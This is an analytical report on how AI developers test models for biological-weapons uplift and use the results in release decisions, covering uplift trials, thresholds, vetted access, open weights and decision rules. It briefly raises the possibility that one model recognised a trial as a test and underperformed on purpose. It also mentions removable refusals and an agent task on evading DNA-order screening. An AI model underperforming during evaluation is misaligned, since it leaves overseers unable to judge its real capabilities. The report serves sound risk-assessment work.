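However, the 63% is not the chance of an attack. One answer may be wrong or solve only a minor part of the problem, and the attacker still has to do the physical work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) also describes "societal safeguards" outside the AI system, such as supply-chain security, which a refusal test doesn't cover. And someone who needs 100 attempts to get one answer leaves 99 refused requests in the developer's records.

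### What developers can learn from monitoring

Records of real use show what users actually ask for, which no test can show. The Irish Times reports that Google DeepMind has a team that investigates suspicious activity on its models, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all monitor how accounts behave. GovAI notes that current safeguard evaluations mostly cover the model and leave out this monitoring, so outsiders know little about how well it works.

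Investigators can follow an account over time to see whether a user gives up after a refusal, rewords the request or moves from general questions to practical ones. They can also compare real requests with the ones in their tests. If people with harmful intentions mostly ask about subjects the tests leave out, the developer needs different tests.

The number of flagged requests is much less informative, because nearly all of them may be innocent. Suppose that 10 of a million people who discuss biology with a chatbot intend harm, and that a monitoring system flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 9 people who intend harm and about 1,000 who don't, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users is a real threat. The count can also double because the company made its system more sensitive or gained users, even if nobody's intentions changed.

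Developers publish misuse reports describing accounts they have banned and what the users were trying to do. One well-documented case can show that a certain kind of person wants a certain kind of help. But developers choose which cases to publish, and they have good reasons to withhold details about biology. To estimate how common misuse is, readers would also need to know how many accounts the developer monitored, how many flags it investigated and how many proved harmless. Even then, the report would include only misuse the developer detected.

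Each developer also sees only the requests made to its own service. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer sees their requests. The most careful attackers are probably the least likely to appear in the records, so the people whom monitoring catches may be less competent than those it misses.

### Why few known incidents are weak evidence of low risk

In July 2026, research from the University of Cambridge described how Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. According to The Irish Times, the militants used AI for combat operations and designing explosive devices as well as for propaganda. This shows that such groups want technical help and can access leading products, but it isn't evidence about biological weapons.

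The record for biology is much thinner. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October 2026, states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen. That statement covers autonomous agents, not people who use AI as an assistant. There also appears to be no confirmed public case of a biological attack in which help from AI was decisive. Police and intelligence services may know of plots they haven't made public, and an investigation may never establish what a suspect learned from a chatbot.

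The absence of known attacks is some evidence against the most alarming claims. Suppose 100 people a year used AI to attempt a biological attack, each with a 1% chance of success. The probability of no successes in four years, roughly the time that chatbots have been in wide use, would be only about 2%. But if two people a year tried, each with a 10% chance, that probability would be 43%. The absence of known attacks is therefore better evidence that attempts are rare than that an attempt would fail.

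Four years is also a very small sample. Even if the chance of a successful attack were 50% every year, there would be about a 6% chance of going four years without one. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but the incident record alone can barely rule it out.

Most of the incident record comes from systems much weaker than today's, and it might take months or years for anyone to notice the result of a project started with a 2026 model. The same record would look reassuring shortly before a first attack, because incidents can provide a warning only after someone has attempted an attack.

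## How results have been used in release decisions

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before there is a record of incidents, using test results that leave the size of the risk uncertain. Since 2025, developers facing this uncertainty have added protections to one public model, restricted another to approved organisations and published a third for anyone to download.

### Precaution at Anthropic and OpenAI

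In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The standard includes security controls against theft of the model's parameters and deployment measures that make it harder to get the model's help with weapons of mass destruction.

Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on Anthropic's main capability tests. Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, which was enough to trigger that standard under its own rules. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the stronger standard applies either when a model reaches a capability threshold or when the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan says, "We're not claiming affirmatively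 we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic could relax the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which could do research online, operate a web browser and run code. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and released it with the corresponding safeguards, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It then treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 the same way (*GPT-5* system card). NTI's *Risky Business* praised the ChatGPT agent decision as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

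Precaution makes sense when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, mostly by blocking legitimate scientists' requests, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 50. If the safeguards work, they are justified when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. Withholding the model might do 20 units of harm, because nobody could use it, so even if no safeguards were available, withholding it would be justified only above 40%. A developer who puts the chance at 10% should therefore add safeguards and release the model.

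But that conclusion holds only if the safeguards work, and capability tests provide no evidence that they do. A precautionary rating also becomes less informative over time. Once models do well on every available test, a developer can't rule out danger for any of them, so they all get the same rating.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Developers now need thresholds that separate a model that might help a novice from one that might help experts make something worse. Anterola and colleagues compared the three leading companies' biological thresholds as of July 2026:

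| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: significantly helps actors such as expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or does the whole engineering process without people |
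| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None published |

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers novel ones. Anthropic has provisionally treated CB-1 as crossed since Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's own threshold.

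For CB-2, Anthropic's policy calls for a compelling argument about whether a model has crossed the threshold, and doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that it had. The evidence used in 2025 and 2026 included Anthropic's uplift trials with trained biologists, in which Claude Opus 4 raised protocol scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 came just short of a twofold level that Anthropic had set beforehand. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples are small and lack confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial as a test and underperformed.

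Claude Mythos Preview did better than about 75% of human participants on a test of modelling how biological sequences work. Anthropic called this an early indicator, necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. The evidence that the models had not reached CB-2 included Mythos Preview's uplift trial, which produced no fully viable plan, and experts' low opinion of Claude Mythos 5.1's strategic judgment.

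In each of these arguments, the model has not crossed the threshold because it lacks an ability that a novel-weapons project needs. This can be a good argument, since lacking one essential ability can matter more than passing many tests. But it is weakened by the fact that CB-2 concerns teams that already have experts. A team with good judgment of its own may not need the model's judgment, and could still get significant help from the model with everything else.

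Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that, taken "at face value", the CB-2 wording already applies to many models, because they give significant help to people working on novel weapons. The company considers that reading too literal and says it will probably revise the text. It also finds CB-1 too loosely specified to judge with confidence. The finding that a model is below CB-2 therefore depends on both the test results and Anthropic's view of what the threshold was meant to cover.

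Anthropic also seems to apply a different burden of proof to CB-2. In 2025, it applied protections when it could not rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic found it "less clear" that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were below CB-2, but did not treat either as having crossed it. "Less clear" is weaker than "cannot rule out", and stricter measures for CB-2 would presumably cost more. Still, outsiders can't tell how unclear the evidence would have to become before Anthropic acted.

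### Beam's release and its trial against Kimi K3

Reflection AI, an American developer, made a different kind of argument for its first open-weight model, Beam. It released the weights on 16 October 2026, according to the journalist Matt Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026). The report on its safety tests is dated 5 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026). That was too late for criticism of the report's reasoning to influence the release.

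Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", which it defines as no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders and no material expansion of threats relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating therefore mainly measures whether Beam adds to what people can already download. Broadband Breakfast notes that it was not a finding that Beam posed no danger.

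Beam's results on the capability tests were mixed. It ranked first of 13 open-weight models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, though its lead was smaller than the test can reliably distinguish. It ranked eighth in general molecular biology and eleventh on two agent tasks. One of those tasks involved evading the screening of DNA orders. Beam averaged 27.9% on it, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, averaged 46.2%. When the evaluators counted only the best of three attempts at each item, Beam rose to fifth place with 51.6%. This score is more relevant for a user who can recognise a good attempt.

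Reflection also ran a small trial with people, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats as one input to the rating. Twenty participants with no university education in science or engineering had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had, and they could use no other resources. An expert graded each plan against 14 weighted requirements, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

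The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection reports that the difference is not statistically significant but still counts it as slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3. It also concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift.

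The trial had no group without AI, so it can't measure uplift directly. It can still limit how large Beam's uplift could be, because scores can't fall below zero. If the Beam group averaged 0.4 points, Beam can't have raised that average by more than 0.4. The small sample is a bigger problem for the Beam result. Only one of ten people scored above zero, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would do so with Beam extends to about 45%. The missing control group matters more for the person who scored 56, because nobody can tell whether Kimi K3 or that person's own ability produced the plan.

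Some of the zeros could also come from refusals, since Beam refused far more harmful requests than Kimi K3 did on SecureBio's refusal benchmark. The low scores would then partly reflect a safeguard that users can remove. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, another open-weight developer, describes how it tried to address this problem by fine-tuning versions of its Inkling models as part of its assessment. Outside testers still found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models.

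### The marginal-risk argument

Reflection and Thinking Machines both rely on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Attackers can download Kimi K3 whether or not Reflection releases Beam. If Beam is no more useful to them than Kimi K3, withholding it would prevent little harm, and everyone else would lose a useful model. Researchers would also be unable to inspect its weights for flaws.

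This is a reasonable argument about a single release, but comparing test scores can miss several ways a model adds risk, such as by being cheaper to run. Reflection advertises that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many similar models. A model that is no more capable but much cheaper to run could still help more people, or let the same person make more attempts. A trial that gives each participant one model for five hours can't detect these effects.

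Attackers can also combine models, so if Kimi K3 is better at one step and Beam at another, someone with both may do better than someone with only one, even if Beam scores lower overall. The comparison also doesn't measure how dangerous the existing model is. If Kimi K3 is already dangerous, a model that adds nothing to it can be equally dangerous and still be rated "Limited".

Trials this small also make it easy to miss the "boiling frog" problem, in which gains from successive models add up. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed with the best existing model, 30% with the next model, and 60% with the one after that. The developer of each new model runs a trial with ten people per group and compares the model only with the previous one. The chance of finding a statistically significant difference is about 6% in the first trial and 12% in the second. Most of the time, neither developer would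 find a significant increase, even though the success rate had grown sixfold across the two releases.

OpenAI's threshold for High avoids this problem in principle because it compares a model with the tools of 2021, a baseline that never moves. In practice, a fixed baseline becomes hard to use. Researchers can't easily recruit a control group that has learned nothing from chatbots, and eventually every new model will beat the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline also can't show what withholding one particular model would achieve. It is better for judging how much risk has accumulated, while a moving baseline is better for judging what a single release adds.

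### Vetted access

A developer can give a model only to people or organisations it has checked, instead of releasing it publicly or withholding it. OpenAI does this with GPT-Rosalind, a line of models for biology and drug development that it introduced in April 2026 with customers including Moderna and Amgen. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card rated that version High in biology but below Critical.

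OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training, but differs in what it will answer and who may use it. Organisations must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use and control over who has access. They must also get qualified people to review the model's output before using it in an experiment or a publication. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

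GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have identical weights, so OpenAI's tests of them show unusually clearly how safeguards change a capability score. On a set of questions about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. The 15-point gap presumably reflects refusals much more than differences in knowledge.

OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, on the assumption that safety training may be hiding the knowledge. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score from below the company's indicative threshold for High, which is 80%, to 85.0%. Counting refusals as correct can overstate a model's ability but won't hide it, so it is a safer way to decide whether a model might be dangerous than counting them as wrong, as Reflection did on some of Beam's tests.

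None of these scores shows whether vetting works. An evaluator would need to know how often OpenAI approves an organisation it should have rejected, how easily someone could steal an approved account, and how well customers supervise their staff. Anterola and colleagues list similar measurements for restricted access to models with cyber capabilities, and say that some of the data may not be public. Vetting also changes who the likely attacker is. It excludes most lone novices, but an approved user who wanted to cause harm would probably have training, colleagues and a laboratory. Evidence about novices, which makes up much of the published research, is therefore of limited use for estimating the remaining risk.

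Vetting could still reduce the harm from over-refusal, because a developer can answer an approved laboratory's questions without answering everyone's. Vetting is much harder to apply to open weights, since any recipient could pass on a copy. Broadband Breakfast notes that Reflection gives only vetted organisations early access to Laser, a tool for testing cybersecurity defences, although the company releases its models openly by default. Reflection's safety framework allows it to withhold a model if severe risks would be irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which a model's degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety and the context of its use, rather than on a general commitment to openness.

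### Who sets the thresholds

In all of these cases, the company that wanted to release the model also set the threshold, chose the tests and judged the result. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies set thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't check. A company with a weak threshold can then claim to meet much the same commitments as a company with a strict one, which puts pressure on the strict company to relax its own.

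Their clearest example comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI applied its safeguards for High capability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered no requirements.

One proposal is a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, which each company could exceed. The threshold would be based on the expected harm that AI adds, multiplied by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for access through a public service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. A model could therefore be acceptable to release to approved laboratories but not as open weights.

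They acknowledge that the method works poorly for biology. The companies' lower thresholds already resemble each other, but each existing test is either saturated, not accepted across companies, or relevant to only part of the pathway. Unlike cybersecurity researchers, biosecurity researchers have almost no real attacks to check their estimates against, so their figures for each step would be experts' guesses.

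The structure of the pathway is also uncertain, because an apparent bottleneck may have routes around it. If a step has three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An assessment that considered only one route would put the chance at 20%.

Anterola and colleagues propose a specification for a future biology threshold. It would apply when simulations based on expert estimates showed a large enough increase in an attacker's chance of success, for example a doubling, at the 90th percentile. Read literally, this requires one simulated scenario in ten to exceed a doubling, which is a fairly cautious rule. The increase would also have to come from the physical and practical steps that currently limit attackers.

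Developers have a serious case for judging each model individually. Once most models score near the maximum on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. A fixed cutoff can also flag an ability that turns out not to matter or miss one that nobody anticipated. For example, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, read literally, would cover many existing models, although it was meant for much greater risks. An expert who reads the transcripts may make a better decision than someone applying a rule written a year earlier.

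A company under commercial pressure can reinterpret a vague threshold after seeing the result, and outsiders can't easily tell this from honest judgment. Companies could keep most of the flexibility that vague thresholds give them by stating beforehand which results would normally change their decision and explaining any exception to an outside reviewer, as Anthropic did when it showed SecureBio its unredacted biology report.

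Measuring models the same way would help even without a shared threshold. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published score on SecureBio's World Class Biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% on the day it launched GPT-Rosalind-6. Astra had taken the test with web search, while the models it was compared with had not. The error was small, but a two-point difference could decide whether a model crosses a fixed threshold.

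### What the law adds

Governments have so far mostly made developers' own commitments more formal. Under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which all the leading developers have adopted, companies set thresholds above which they would consider risks intolerable without adequate mitigation. In a 2025 comparison cited by Anterola and colleagues, METR found that only nine of twelve published safety policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

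The laws in California and New York define catastrophic risk much more broadly than CB-2, Anthropic's upper threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws cover cases where a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. CB-2 concerns damage far beyond that of COVID-19, which killed millions. A model could therefore be well below CB-2 and still pose a risk that the laws cover.

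California's SB-53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, but not for falling short of a common standard. This makes published promises more meaningful, but it may also encourage companies to promise less, since a precise threshold is easier to violate than a vague one.

The EU's AI Act could eventually support stronger oversight through its code of practice for developers. A consortium led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI is working on how to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the Act, with the research group SaferAI responsible for risk modelling, its specialism. Anterola and colleagues find no body that currently has the power both to audit developers against a common threshold and to impose consequences on those that cross it.

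## Choosing the question and the test for an access decision

No outside body sets thresholds, so each developer still decides who gets a new model and in what form. A test helps with that decision only if some result would change it. If a company will put filters on its chatbot whatever the results, it has little use for another set of questions on which the model outscores virologists.

### A procedure in five steps

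1. Name the decision and its options. "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague to act on. "Should we publish the weights in March, offer the model only through our own service, or wait?" has answers that lead to different actions.
2. Name the actor and the pathway. A student who wants to copy a known pathogen and a trained team that wants to modify one need different help, so a test built around the student may be useless for the team.
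3. Find the uncertainty that separates the options. If the developer would choose the same option whether or not novices can use the model's advice, a trial with novices can't help.
4. Choose the cheapest test whose result could change the choice. The cost includes delay, and any hazard the test creates, as well as money.
5. Write down beforehand what each result would lead to, including an inconclusive one.

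The third step should come before choosing from existing tests. For the fourth step, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends benchmarks and laboratory tasks to assess autonomous research and hazardous knowledge, expert red teaming to assess generating and judging ideas, and uplift studies to assess help with troubleshooting. The following table also covers safeguards, vetting and open weights.

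| Question | Suitable method | What a result supports | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model know too little to be a useful adviser? | Hard question set, run without refusals | A low score helps rule the ability out; a high score calls for more tests | Whether people can use the answers |
| Can it do computer-based work alone? | Agent tasks with biological tools | Ability on those tasks in that set-up | Whether the designs or plans work in a laboratory |
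| Can it give experts ideas or judgment they lack? | Specialist red teaming, then a trial with trained people | One clear example shows that the ability exists; a trial estimates its effect | Whether a team would achieve more over months |
| Do novices plan better with it? | Written trial with a control group | An effect on those people's plans | Whether anyone could carry out the plans |
| Do novices get further in the laboratory? | Laboratory trial with a control group | An effect on those tasks | Other pathways, longer practice, newer models |
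| Do refusals and filters hold? | Refusal test and adversarial testing of the product | A failure rate for similar requests on that date | New ways round them; downloaded copies |
| Does vetting keep the wrong people out? | Fictitious applications, audits of accounts | A rough error rate | Insiders with real credentials |
| Would open weights add to what people can already download? | The same tests on this model and the best open ones, after fine-tuning | A difference on those tasks | Gains that add up over several releases |

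The Frontier Model Forum doubts that any single evaluation will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and considers it unclear which combination would. A sensible first test is one that could end the inquiry, such as an easy test that a weak model would fail. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study, so a fourfold gain on written questions and no clear gain in a laboratory don't average out to a moderate gain.

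### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a model needs safeguards, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the loss they would avert if the model does need them. Adding them is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C ÷ L.

This gives the 2% threshold from the earlier example, in which safeguards caused a loss of 1 unit and prevented a loss of 50. A developer who is 95% sure that the model doesn't need safeguards should still add them, because the remaining 5% chance is above that threshold.

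"Cannot rule out" can therefore justify safeguards without showing that the model is dangerous. At a p of 5%, the model is probably harmless. But the phrase is too vague to be a rule by itself, because a developer can't entirely rule out danger at a p of 0.5% either, and in that case the safeguards would cost 1 unit to avert an expected loss of 0.25 units.

The threshold depends heavily on L, which nobody knows. It is 20% if L is 5 and 0.2% if L is 500. Two people who both put p at 5% may disagree about safeguards because they disagree about how bad an attack would be, and testing the model will not settle that disagreement. Safeguards that only partly work raise the threshold. If they would avert 30 of the 50 units, p has to exceed 3.3%.

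### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose a developer puts p at 10% and can run the hypothetical biology test from earlier, which 95% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones pass. If the model passes, p rises to 13%, and the developer adds safeguards, as it would have done without the test. If the model fails, p falls to 1.8%, just under the threshold, and the developer leaves them out.

A failure would change the developer's choice, but the test is still worth very little. The model has a 27.5% chance of failing, so skipping the safeguards after a failure saves 0.275 units on average. But there is a 0.5% chance that the model fails and is dangerous, which would cause a loss of 50 units, or 0.25 on average. The net gain is 0.025 units, a fortieth of what the safeguards cost. If the test costs more than that, the developer does better to add the safeguards without testing. If the model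 is certain to pass, as many leading models now are, the test is worth nothing for this decision.

### One model, three options

Imagine a developer with a new language model and three options: public access with safeguards, vetted access for approved laboratories with fewer limits, and open weights. It has the following evidence:

- The model scores 50% on a hard virology test, and experts score 22%.
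- In a written trial, 120 novices planned a laboratory project. The half who used a version without refusals scored 38% on average, and the half with only internet search scored 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 to 15 points.
- Nobody has run a laboratory trial.
- The public version refused all 300 requests in a varied test of harmful ones and answered 97% of harmless ones.

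| Evidence | Public access with safeguards | Vetted access with fewer limits | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark above experts | Relevant: the developer can't rule out danger | More relevant: trained users can phrase questions and check answers | Relevant, but needs a comparison with existing open models |
| Small positive written trial | Relevant: strengthens the case for safeguards | Hardly relevant: the participants were novices | Partly relevant: no refusals, but the baseline was internet search |
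| No laboratory trial | The result would not change the choice | A trial with novices would miss the main actors | The result could decide the choice |
| Good safeguard test | Directly relevant | Does not carry over to a version with fewer limits | Not relevant: users can remove the safeguards |

Suppose that after the benchmark and the written trial, the developer estimates a 25% probability that the model would give novices dangerous help. For public access, that is far above the 2% needed to justify safeguards. Suppose also that a laboratory trial would have a 50% chance of detecting dangerous help if the model gives it, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. A negative result would lower the probability to 15%, and a positive result would raise it to 77%. Both are still above 2%, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the result and has no reason to wait for the trial.

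More adversarial testing of the filters would be a better use of time. The 300 refusals rule out only failure rates above about 1% on similar requests. If skilled testers found a general way round the filters within a day, releasing the model would in effect give the public access without safeguards, and the developer might prefer to delay.

Vetted access excludes most novices, so the written trial shows almost nothing about the remaining risk. A trial with trained biologists would help, but a cheaper first test is to send the vetting team 50 fictitious applications. If the team rejects them all, its error rate for applications of that kind is probably below 6%. It could still approve a real scientist with bad intentions. RAND (2026) argues that defences should differ by actor, because cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while higher costs or a greater chance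 of getting caught are more likely to deter a well-funded group. For approved users, good records and monitoring may therefore matter more than refusals.

Releasing the weights would bring, say, 10 units of benefit beyond what the public service offers, because researchers could inspect and adapt the model. If the model is dangerous, the release would also cause a loss of 50 units. Releasing is then worthwhile only if the probability of danger is below 20% (10 ÷ 50), so at 25% the developer should keep the weights private. The laboratory trial could change that choice, because finding nothing would lower the probability to 15%. The trial would find nothing about 84% of the time. Averaged over all possible results, releasing only when it finds nothing brings 8.4 units of benefit and 6.25 units of loss. The trial is therefore worth about 2.1 units, 85 times as much as the biology test in the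 earlier calculation.

But downloaded copies can stay in use for years, so the loss might be 200 instead of 50. The developer should then release the model only if the probability of dangerous help is below 5%, and a trial that leaves it at 15% can't justify release. A larger trial with a 95% chance of detecting dangerous help could justify release if it found nothing, because the probability would then fall below 2%.

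Before paying for either trial, the developer could run its existing tests on the best open models. If those models help novices as much as the developer's own model does, releasing it adds less than the full loss. The developer should also test its model with biological software, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that agents and tools together may have abilities that neither shows alone.

### Describing the attacker before an open release

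The developer of an open model has to consider everyone who might download it, and a label such as "novice" covers very different people. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Q. Zhang (2026) proposes describing each attacker before designing a test, using six attributes: skill with AI models, knowledge of the field, organisation, facilities, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Money, for example, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

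One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory for one to six months, with less than $1,000. Because this person already knows the field, a knowledge quiz would be a poor test of what they gain from a model. Zhang suggests giving planning tasks to doctoral or postdoctoral researchers instead.

A profile also helps evaluators choose settings that they might otherwise pick out of habit, such as how many attempts the model gets or how long participants can practise. Zhang cites a set of 272 terrorism cases, most of them unrelated to biology, in which about half involved more than 95 days of planning. The laboratory trial of 153 novices lasted eight weeks, so a patient attacker could have more time than the volunteers did.

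In April 2026, Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Some policies described a recognisable kind of attacker, such as G42's "individual with only introductory biology experience", but at least three described no attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the developers that had largely not published such descriptions, even though they publish open-weight models and so can't correct a mistake after release.

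Nobody appears to have tested whether profiles lead to better evaluations. The six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, so developers still have to decide which few to test. The levels are also easy to misapply. Zhang describes his microbiologist as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, but rates the microbiologist at the level of someone who can run their own copy of a model. This difference matters for open weights because a person who runs their own copy can avoid the developer's filters.

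People can also make up for a lack of skill with AI models more easily than for a lack of the other attributes, because once one expert publishes a version of the model without safeguards, people without that skill can use it. The developer of an open model should therefore assume that even a beginner has access to a version that an expert has modified.

Profiles can make a test more relevant but not conclusive. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian members of parliament that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. His claim is about right for a model that beats experts, but it seems too strong for a small model that fails easy tests.

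### Settling the meaning of a result in advance

A developer that sees a test result before deciding how to interpret it can usually find a reading that favours release. McCaslin and colleagues give sample wording for an interpretation that evaluators would register with a third party before running the test. In their example, novices score 60%, so a model score below 60% counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score counts only as minor evidence that the model has this ability, and leads to more testing.

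*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon made such choices for a large study of attack planning. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Participants in the biological part needed at least one relevant university-level course but could not have a biology degree. The scenarios involved at least 100 casualties, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

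Amazon compared plans that people wrote with and without the model. It also had one group write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second, to test whether the model helps people improve an existing plan. But no group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time.

The study's findings also depend on the criterion. For each of the four kinds of weapon, graders rated instructions in some plans written with the model as equal to an expert's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. If Amazon had waited for the results before choosing between the two criteria, it could have reported a problem for all four kinds of weapon or for just one.

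"Material" in this framework means both statistically significant and large enough to matter, which is more than the decision rule requires for safeguards with few drawbacks. Gupta and colleagues separate preliminary warning signs from confirmed findings. A developer might add filters in response to a warning sign but wait for confirmation before withholding a model that would otherwise be very useful.

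An inconclusive result needs a planned response too. For a laboratory trial, a developer might plan to strengthen safeguards if the confidence interval for the difference in success rates lies entirely above zero, to relax them if it lies entirely below 5 percentage points, and otherwise to leave them unchanged. Under this plan, the trial of 153 novices would have led to no change, because its interval extended from below zero to 6.9 points.

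A developer could also attach an action to each of the hypothetical trial results that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its forecasters.

### Regular trials to check faster tests

Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, while a good laboratory trial takes months. In his article for METR, Luca Righetti proposes scheduling trials independently of launches. Developers would keep running quick benchmarks on every model, and researchers would run an in-depth trial about twice a year to check how well the benchmarks predict what people can do.

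Successive trials could show whether models with higher benchmark scores also give people more help, and so how far developers can rely on benchmarks between trials. But two trials a year would provide only six comparisons in three years, and each could be as imprecise as the 2025 trial's main result. Complete successes are rare, so results on easier intermediate steps would probably be more useful for checking benchmarks.

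Righetti argues that cost is less of an obstacle than people assume:

| Assessment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laboratory trial of 153 novices | $1.9 million |
| Virology Capabilities Test | about $0.4 million (estimate) |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million |

Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on each new model, which makes it cheaper per model than a trial. However, models often beat experts within months, and the benchmark is then much less useful for ruling out danger. The trial cost about $12,400 per participant, but most of its costs were fixed, so a larger one could cost less per participant. Righetti notes that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But splitting the same participants among more models would leave fewer people in each group and make effects harder to detect.

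He considers staff the main constraint. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and future teams will have to solve new problems, such as how to teach novices to use each new model well. He suggests that AI companies could pool their contributions or government institutes could run the trials.

The proposal depends on developers being able to reverse a release. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the 2025 trial from June to August and published the results the following February, about eight months after it began. Suppose a dangerous model without adequate safeguards causes 10 units of expected harm a year and stays in use for five years. If a trial reveals the problem after eight months and the developer fixes the safeguards on its own service, the expected harm is about 7 units. If the developer has released the weights, it can't recall them, and the expected harm could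 be 50 units. The evidence for open-weight models therefore has to come before release. METR acknowledges in its article that the approach doesn't work for releases that developers can't undo, or where a few months of higher risk would be intolerable.

Even for a hosted model, a late warning helps only if the developer can act on it. Righetti therefore distinguishes when a company should start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. Filters for dangerous biological requests probably took months to develop, so a company that waits for a worrying trial result before starting won't have them ready in time. RAND makes a similar argument about protections across society, some of which will take years to build.

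### What a report has to state

Other organisations can use a result only if they know what the evaluators tested and how. The evaluation report needs to give the exact model version, settings, tools and active safeguards, as well as the tasks, scoring, baseline and effort spent on elicitation. For studies with people, it also needs to describe the participants, their training with AI, the time they had and the uncertainty in the result. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for different user groups, and to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure separately. With a single average, readers could miss that a model helps only trained people, or only with planning.

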